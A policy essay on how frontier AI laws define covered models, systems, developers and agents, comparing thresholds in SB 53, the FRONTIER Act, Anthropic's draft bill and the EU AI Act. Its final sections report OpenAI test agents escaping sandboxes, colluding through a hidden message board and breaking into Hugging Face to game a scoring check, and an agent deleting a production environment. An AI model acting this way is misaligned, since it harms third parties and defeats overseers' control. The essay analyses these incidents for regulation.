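ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A law about danger should use the second kind of result, since a criminal would use whatever set-up worked best. A statute could refer to the best performance that a competent evaluator can obtain with tools available to users, and leave the details to a testing protocol. The test also has to measure a dangerous capability. ARC-AGI-3 measures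 how efficiently a model learns simple closed games, and a model could do well on it without being able to attack a power grid.

### Defining models by risk

A risk criterion could in theory exclude a very capable model that was demonstrably safe, so that the burden fell only on dangerous models. Executive Order 14110 partly took this approach by listing dangerous tasks.

Risk, however, depends not only on the model but also on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how well society can defend itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can judge this from the model alone, because so much depends on how other people build it into products and use it. This objection is more convincing for harms such as bad legal advice than for cyberattacks, where an evaluator can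 watch a model break into a test computer.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed policy framework for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all rely on the phrase. Evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even a model's capability in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The institute compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

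Risk is also a circular test for coverage. If a developer's safeguards reduced the risk so far that the model no longer met the definition, the law would stop requiring those safeguards. The European Commission avoids this by disregarding safety measures when it classifies models. Risk is better used within the duties, to determine how much protection a covered model needs.

### Developers' own danger levels

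The largest developers already grade their own models by danger, and a legislator might want to use those grades in law. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

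OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

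This designation has advantages as a legal trigger. OpenAI had full access to the model, tested it on realistic targets and reached its conclusion before release. The definition does not depend on how OpenAI trained Astra, so it would apply equally to a model made another way.

But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The published examples concern browser software and an operating system, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that these were not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation when the label had few direct legal consequences. It might interpret the same evidence differently if the label triggered a licence requirement or a delay of several months.

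A dispute of this kind has already arisen under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company's own levels can have legal effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "High" level for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against model misbehaviour that its framework required at that level.

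OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and internal judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

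Tying a legal class to levels that developers define themselves would also penalise companies for being candid about risk. A company with a strict scale would take on more duties than a rival with a lax one, and any company could reduce its duties by rewriting its framework. For these reasons, a developer's declaration should be enough to bring a model within the law but should never be necessary. The duties would apply to Astra if its developer declared it Critical, and a regulator could still apply a statutory definition to a rival's model if the rival declared nothing.

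A drafter would also have to choose when the rule starts to apply. OpenAI tightened its security and paused some work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it confirmed the designation. A law triggered by confirmation would have applied later than the company's own precautions.

### Novelty

The Institute for Law and AI calls its fourth option an "epistemic" element. A law with this element would apply to models that regulators do not yet understand.

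The institute's precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list is "new", and a company must go through the agency before manufacturing it. Whether a chemical is new does not depend on how dangerous it is, and the list includes some dangerous ones. The class of new substances also updates automatically, because substances leave it as they become familiar.

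The 10^26 threshold began as a rough measure of novelty. The institute estimates that the largest models at the time used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would have used at least twice as many as any model people had studied. That reasoning stopped applying once developers passed the threshold, because later models above it will be much less novel than the first. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027.

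Chemicals are easier to list than models because a chemical has a fixed structure that a chemist can check against the list. Every training run produces different weights, so every model is literally new, and a regulator would have to decide how different a model must be to count as new. Better tools can also make a familiar model unfamiliar again, as Astra's two scores suggest. The institute concludes that a workable rule would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator with a set procedure for classifying models.

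Novelty is a good reason to require testing and reporting, which help regulators understand a model, but safeguards should not depend on it. If a regulator confirmed that a model could help build a weapon, the model would be better understood and so no longer count as novel, and the safeguard requirement would lapse just when it was most needed.

### Inputs as a first filter

Inputs have a poor record as a measure of danger, but they are the only criterion on the list that a developer can calculate before the model exists. Some duties have to start that early, because training and testing can themselves be dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. A rule that required secure testing only for models that had already failed a test would have applied too late.

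Wang and colleagues, who generally want legislators to regulate uses and consequences, accept technical proxies as a last resort under three conditions. A neutral rule must be demonstrably impractical, the danger must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the proxy must outweigh its harms. Rules on security during training meet the first two conditions fairly well, because a later penalty cannot undo a catastrophe. The third depends on how much the law requires of developers whose models it covers by mistake. A duty to notify a regulator and run some tests is a small burden on the developer of a harmless model, but a long approval process could delay that developer by a year.

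Several proposals would add a capability test or replace the filter with one. Sexton calls computation a workable proxy but wants Congress to also allow designations based on capability, made in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Maldonado goes further and wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national rules based on capability, which he says should "evolve as the technology does" (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

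All of these depend on tests that do not yet work well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a related objection to OpenAI's framework, which would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it measures. The same objection applies to Maldonado's plan. CAISI needs the companies' technical knowledge, but they should not be able to choose the harness or the scoring rule.

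Sexton's approach is safer for now because the filter keeps working while the tests improve. SB 1047 showed that it matters how a drafter combines the two parts. If duties apply only to models that both exceed the computation threshold and pass a capability test, efficient models escape every duty. If meeting either condition triggers the full set of duties, they also fall on models that were expensive to train but turned out weak. A drafter can avoid both results by applying the two parts in sequence. A developer whose model exceeds a fairly low computation threshold would have to notify the regulator, secure the model and have it tested. The test results would then determine whether the heavier duties applied.

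With a threshold of 10^25 operations, all three hypothetical models would be tested. The developers of Models A and B would face the full duties because of their models' capabilities, and Model C's developer would be exempt once tests showed that the model was weak. A distilled model that took only 10^24 operations would still avoid automatic testing, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests below the threshold. It would use that power mostly in response to tips, either from an outside researcher who had found a worrying capability or from a developer that had rated its own model as highly dangerous.

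## Choosing the regulated unit: model, system or developer

The regulated unit is the thing to which a law attaches its duties. It can be a model, an AI system built around the model, or the company that develops them. Drafters choose a unit twice, once to decide who must comply and again to decide what each duty concerns. For example, a law can apply its criterion to models to determine which companies must comply, and then require those companies to vet their staff.

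### What each unit covers

A model is the easiest unit to test before release. Evaluators can study one fixed set of weights, and a developer that corrects a fault in those weights corrects it in every product that uses them. But testing the model alone can mislead, because the model's abilities depend on the tools and software around it. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same model.

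An AI system is closer to what people use. Evaluators can see which tools it has, what its filters block and which accounts it can open. Regulating systems is difficult because any company can build one on somebody else's model, so there are very many of them, and most are harmless.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the burden with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI systems to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system made decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Better drafting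 could have avoided that result, but it would not have helped business users detect a tendency to deceive that a model had acquired in training.

Frontier developers are few, and an agency can still find them after their techniques change. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten companies at the frontier in the United States. A law about developers can also cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how a company guards its research secrets. But a company too small to fall under the law may still produce something dangerous.

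US legislators have moved towards making developers the main regulated unit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, while SB 1047 would also have placed them on computing providers and auditors.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so a company has to know which it provides. A company that changes a product also has to know whether it has modified the model or only something around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found no agreed boundary between models and systems after reviewing 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents.

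One study found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many definitions of a model describe it only as part of a system, so a company can't tell from them where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. Most of the official definitions derive from work at the OECD, and later OECD revisions made the ambiguity worse. The word "model" adds to the confusion because it originally meant a representation of something in the world, and a language model that has gone through post-training does not obviously represent anything.

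Sun and colleagues propose definitions at two levels. Their conceptual definitions describe what models and systems are and how they relate. Their operational definitions, which officials could apply in practice, cover only today's neural networks:

- a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture; and
- a system consists of the model and additional components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

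This test is easy to apply to most parts of a chatbot. The weights belong to the model, while a filter that blocks certain answers and a database that the chatbot searches belong to the system. The test is harder to apply to a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a customer trains to specialise a model. Because the customer trains those parameters, the definition seems to place them inside the model, which would mean that the customer has modified it.

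The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT in Italy is a harder case. Italy's data protection authority banned the service over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures for users. Under the proposed definitions, the disclosures changed the system, but any personal data that GPT-3.5 had absorbed would have remained in its trained parameters. The authority had regulated the system to solve a problem in the model. A clear boundary between the two would have shown the authority that its remedy left the model unchanged, although it would not have removed the data.

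A clear boundary can also help a company avoid responsibility. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images. When regulators objected, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of numerical descriptions of faces. The proposed definitions support that distinction, but the algorithm and the database are parts of one system, so a duty on the system's provider would cover both. Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law were the main factor in where Clearview could continue operating.

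A Chinese court treated the system as the unit when it convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It did not blame the developer of the underlying model, because the app's developers had added components that elicited the material.

The operational definition would be risky in a statute because it assumes that a model has trained parameters and that these are separate from everything else. In a product that keeps adjusting its parameters during use, every conversation would modify the model. The conceptual definitions suit legislation better, and the operational ones suit guidance that officials can replace.

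### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this difficulty by basing the trigger for regulation on the company. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They do not reject rules on models and uses altogether, and they take no position on how strict the duties should be.

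Their argument begins with computation thresholds. They don't object to proxies, which the law uses often, but they think computation is becoming a worse one. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

Counting the computation is also becoming harder. Engineers often restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, and legislators have to decide whether the lost computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. A covered model might also produce a more efficient network design, which its developer could use to train a new model with too little computation to reach the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered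 because of its origin. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in only one of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan then consider replacing the computation test with one based on dangerous properties. Such properties are hard to measure, especially during training. The test would also discourage developers from looking for them, even though the public depends on developers to do so, because a developer who didn't look could stay outside the law.

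Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training technique and use it to build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Testing each model separately might miss what they could do together.

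The last step concerns how stable the product is. US law regulates many financial firms at the company level because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time because drugs are slow to develop and the maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance, since developers continually change their models and have to defend them against new attacks.

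Regulating the company also makes it much less important to decide what counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's rule, for example, o1, o3 and GPT-5 might all count as one model. The company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in whatever it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product.

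Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered work must be aimed at a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's, and must involve training "on extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities". This wording, which they offer only as an illustration, contains the same assumption about data as the US definitions of a foundation model.

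### Objections to using the developer

A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and treat a company and its owner as one, labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer, and banking regulators look for common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden division would also be obvious. This is a good answer for subsidiaries, but a weaker one for a separately controlled laboratory that depends on a large company's money and computers.

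Small companies are a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think it would still be necessary for the leading companies. A second set of rules could cover a manageable number of smaller developers. Strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. A drafter who adopts their trigger should therefore keep a separate power to designate individual models.

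Spending is also a poor measure of danger. One company can spend $1 billion on failed experiments while another makes a discovery for a tenth as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that regulation at this stage is mainly for learning what the dangers are, and that the largest developers are the best place to look. On that view, spending only has to predict where new dangers are likely to appear. This argument supports duties to disclose and to admit inspectors better than it supports a licence requirement, which should depend on evidence about what a company has built.

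One objection that supporters of a spending threshold raise against computation thresholds also applies to their own proposal. If automated research finds much cheaper ways to train models, a developer may need neither 10^26 operations nor $1 billion to reach the frontier. A spending threshold is more neutral about technique than a rule based on data or computation, since every method costs money, but it works only if frontier development stays expensive.

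### Revenue and spending tests in current texts

Existing texts mostly combine a model test with a test of company size. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Other frontier developers have lighter duties. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), from a California legislative committee. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it approved of the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

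Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one to what it is developing, because investors can fund years of research before the company has anything to sell.

The sponsors of the federal bill revised its developer thresholds within two months. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the June 2026 draft, which set tiers at $50 million and $500 million of annual revenue and had no spending test. A company with less than $50 million in revenue was not a frontier developer, whatever it had trained. The FRONTIER Act, which went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July, removed the revenue condition from the lowest tier and added a spending test to the higher ones.

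| FRONTIER Act tier | Model condition | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a frontier model | None | None |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both financial conditions to fall into either of the two higher tiers. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

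The bill measures the totals on the first day of each month, so a company can become a large developer partway through the year. For example, a new company that spends $100 million a month on AI reaches $1 billion after ten months. If it has also trained a frontier model and earned more than $50 million, it becomes a large developer at the start of the eleventh month. After the Act's first year, such a company has 90 days to publish its framework.

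The spending test covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any kind of AI. It would therefore count a car maker's spending on self-driving vehicles, provided the car maker had also trained a frontier model. Counting security and evaluation gives a company near the threshold a slight reason to spend less on both. The drafters could exclude those two items without losing much.

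The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which should prevent most attempts to avoid coverage by dividing a company. But the July text defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", while most legal definitions also include direct control. Read literally, the bill might not treat a parent and its directly owned subsidiary as affiliates. This is probably a drafting mistake, but the sponsors should correct it because the definition is meant to stop related companies from claiming to be separate.

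Although the tiers depend on company size, most of the duties still concern frontier models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover each of its frontier models. OpenAI is a large developer, but its framework would not have to cover a new o1-mini trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill therefore has the administrative advantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a short list of known companies, but not its main safety advantage, which is that regulators can examine everything those companies do.

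### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it represented proposals from the company's Advanced AI Framework, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. That framework, published in June by Anthropic (2026), would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

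1. It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because of the word "or", a company with almost no revenue can still be covered if it spends enough. The model condition does not mention a broad data set, so it is more neutral than the FRONTIER Act's. The framework also suggests adding a capability threshold later, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train.

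Several of its duties apply to the whole company. Developers would have to protect training techniques as well as weights, and guard against threats from their own staff. Every six months they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to others and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would cover a new model like o1-mini.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill would let the government block a model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of great harm. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

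Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction, because in June 2026 the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, Commerce could never set standards for them, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

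Supporters of AI regulation disagreed about how bad the draft was. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Ramakrishnan calling it "astonishingly bad". It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still limit the emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

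Anthropic's interest affects the framework's enforcement provisions more than its size thresholds. Anthropic spends enough on computing to be covered under any of the thresholds in these texts, so exempting small companies would not exempt it and may help its competitors. Combining a model test with a revenue or spending test is therefore worth considering separately from the rest of the draft.

### A laboratory that the tiers do not reach

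Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion in one year on a new kind of system that learns by acting in simulated worlds, without a prepared data set. The laboratory earns $10 million from consulting, no larger company controls it, and it has trained no model that meets the legal definition of a frontier model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory is not a large frontier developer. A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun training a frontier model. The laboratory has done neither, so its $2 billion makes no difference. It falls outside the very large tier for the same reason.

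If a court decided that the new system was a frontier model after all, the laboratory would meet the large tier's $1 billion spending test but fail its revenue test, because it earns $10 million and the test requires $50 million. It would belong only to the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. It could stay there by keeping the system for its own use and selling nothing, which is when outsiders would know least about what the system could do.

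| Text | Model condition | Size condition | Is the laboratory covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | Not met | Not met, because revenue is below $500 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not met | Spending met, revenue not met | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Not met | Neither part met | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Met only if a model took more than 10^25 operations | Met through spending | Only if the model condition is met |
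| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | Met if the work involves training on "datasets" | Open to argument |

The period over which a law measures spending also matters. If the laboratory spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would spend about $667 million a year. That is below the annual thresholds in Anthropic's framework and in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, but the laboratory would still meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, which uses total spending over 36 months.

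A drafter could cover the laboratory by combining the best parts of these texts. The law would apply to any developer that had trained a frontier model, or that had spent $1 billion over 36 months on work intended to produce broadly capable AI, regardless of the developer's revenue. The second criterion would use Ball and Ramakrishnan's description of the work's aim without their reference to data sets. The laboratory's plans and investor presentations would usually show what it was trying to build.

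The duties would also have to change. A duty to assess "each frontier model" would require nothing from a company without one, so the rule would need to cover any broadly capable model or system under development. At first, a company might only have to register, secure its work and report significant new abilities to the regulator in confidence. Some companies would have to do this for projects that never worked, but the cost would be small for a company spending $2 billion.

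## Applying the rules to AI agents and groups of agents

Few laws on frontier AI mention agents, but some governments have begun to write about them. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) lists rules on intelligent agents from China's internet regulator and a playbook from Singapore. The EU and US frontier laws apply to an agent only indirectly, through its model, the system around that model or the company that trained the model. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model can therefore have several duties in the EU and none under the US frontier laws.

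### An office agent under the EU AI Act

Suppose a software company buys access to a frontier model and builds an agent that can do almost any office task. A retailer subscribes to the agent and uses it to answer customers and keep accounts.

The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, probably one with systemic risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether officials designate it as having systemic risk. Providers of such models must also consider the models' autonomous abilities and use in agents when they manage risks.

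The software company is the provider of an AI system. Because the agent serves many purposes, it is probably a "general-purpose AI system", a category for which Meyers and colleagues found only two substantive provisions in the Act. One concerns cooperation with providers of high-risk systems, and the other gives the AI Office a supervisory role when the same company makes both the model and the system. The software company must also follow the rules for AI systems in general. For example, it may not supply an agent that harmfully manipulates people. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.

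The retailer is a deployer and has few duties while the agent does ordinary office work. That changes if the retailer tells the agent to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the retailer would be responsible for the design of a product it did not build.

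Responsibility is harder to assign if a manager only tells the agent to fill a vacancy and the agent starts scoring applicants to do so. The manager did not knowingly change the system's purpose, and the software company may have prohibited recruitment in its terms of use. Meyers and colleagues expect general agents to move in and out of high-risk uses in this way. A cautious provider could make the agent meet the high-risk requirements all the time, but that would extend them to bookkeeping and other uses that legislators had left out.

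The AI Act is also only part of the law that applies to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules among providers' other obligations. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund within seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, which policy allowed the refund and who could have stopped it.

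### What officials and researchers say about the fit

Henna Virkkunen, who heads EU technology policy, set out the Commission's first views on agents in late 2025. The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked for clarification because the definition of an AI system might not capture an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to outputs "such as" predictions, content and decisions, which leaves the list open-ended. An instruction that an agent sends to a payment program is an output in any ordinary sense, so the definition probably covers actions.

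MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* reports that Virkkunen has described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems. By May 2026 the Commission had updated its published answers to confirm that the Act covers agents, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission treats the existing definitions of systems and models as sufficient, but calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary".

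The answer is clearer about whether the Act applies to agents than about who has which duty. It states that the rules on AI systems and on general-purpose models both apply to them. But the software company in the example does not become the model's provider merely by putting the model in a product.

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), published by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, examines this division of duties in more detail. It treats an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to the model, and its chapter on high-risk systems applies to the agent if the agent's use is high-risk. The paper also matches measures for governing agents to particular articles of the Act.

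A year later, two of his colleagues, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), concluded in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance. It has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer to measure its accuracy against. Meyers and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that negotiates for a user and could get a better deal by lying.

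The Act's requirement for a stop button also rests on the assumption that stopping a system makes it safe. In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati. A stop button would not have restored what Kiro had already deleted. Gardhouse and Oueslati also point out that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. The Act's examples of attacks do not include hidden instructions on a web page that an agent reads and follows.

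Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and AI Office guidance that deal with agents explicitly. These would help with accuracy and stop buttons, but guidance cannot move duties from one company to another. Meyers and colleagues think this limit matters because the deployer chooses an agent's goals, permissions and surroundings, while the Act places most duties on the provider. They also doubt that the rules for models would suit agents. The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of the risk from an agent with access to a company's bank account.

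### Building on a bought model in the United States

The software company would have no duties under California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act or the proposed FRONTIER Act, because it has only bought access to a frontier model, not trained one. It would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state that an agent had escaped its control. Contract, negligence and consumer protection law would still apply if its agent harmed somebody.

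This makes sense because the most dangerous abilities usually come from the model, and its developer can withdraw access from a careless customer. But the developer may not know which tools and accounts a customer has given to an agent. Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring agent builders to report serious incidents to the model's developer, which would pass the reports on to the regulator. This would avoid bringing every builder into the full regime.

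### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the open internet. It also disabled some safeguards so the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the outside investigation.

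*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the full account. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some internal data, including four private code repositories.

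Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents looked for ways to make the scoring program accept a false solution. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because the check they were trying to evade was missing from OpenAI's version.

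The agents also divided the work. One of them sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of its assignments on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that came from this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

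OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. Agent activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

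OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could redact confidential information. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates. The basic sequence of events is more certain because OpenAI's separate report also describes it.

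### Who had which duty

OpenAI trained the models, built the test system and ran every agent, so it would have been responsible whichever unit a law used. But the choice of unit would have affected what it had to do.

| Unit | Duty that could have helped | Did a frontier law impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Assess its abilities and secure it | In the EU, probably for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the prototype |
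| System | Contain the test and monitor its connections | Probably not for a test before release |
| Agent instance | Limit each agent's access and be able to stop it | No |
| Group | Detect unplanned communication and test agents together | No specific duty |
| Developer | Make sure that warnings reach someone who can stop the test | Partly, through safety frameworks and assessments of internal use |

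A rule about released models would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public but played the smaller role. The prototype that did most of the damage probably fell within the EU Act's exception for research. Even a law that covered both models might have led only to separate tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated the danger.

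A rule about systems would have dealt with the missing safeguards. OpenAI reports that the protections it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The same model can therefore be part of a well-protected system for customers and a poorly protected one for researchers.

Most of the earlier mistakes were organisational. Staff noticed the warning signs, but the information did not reach people who understood it and could stop the tests. Examining weights or sandboxes would not have revealed this failure, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the developer as a company. But a general duty to have good procedures would not have limited any agent's access. The incident therefore supports both placing the duty on the developer and specifying what the developer must do about instances and groups.

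### When the danger arises during a test

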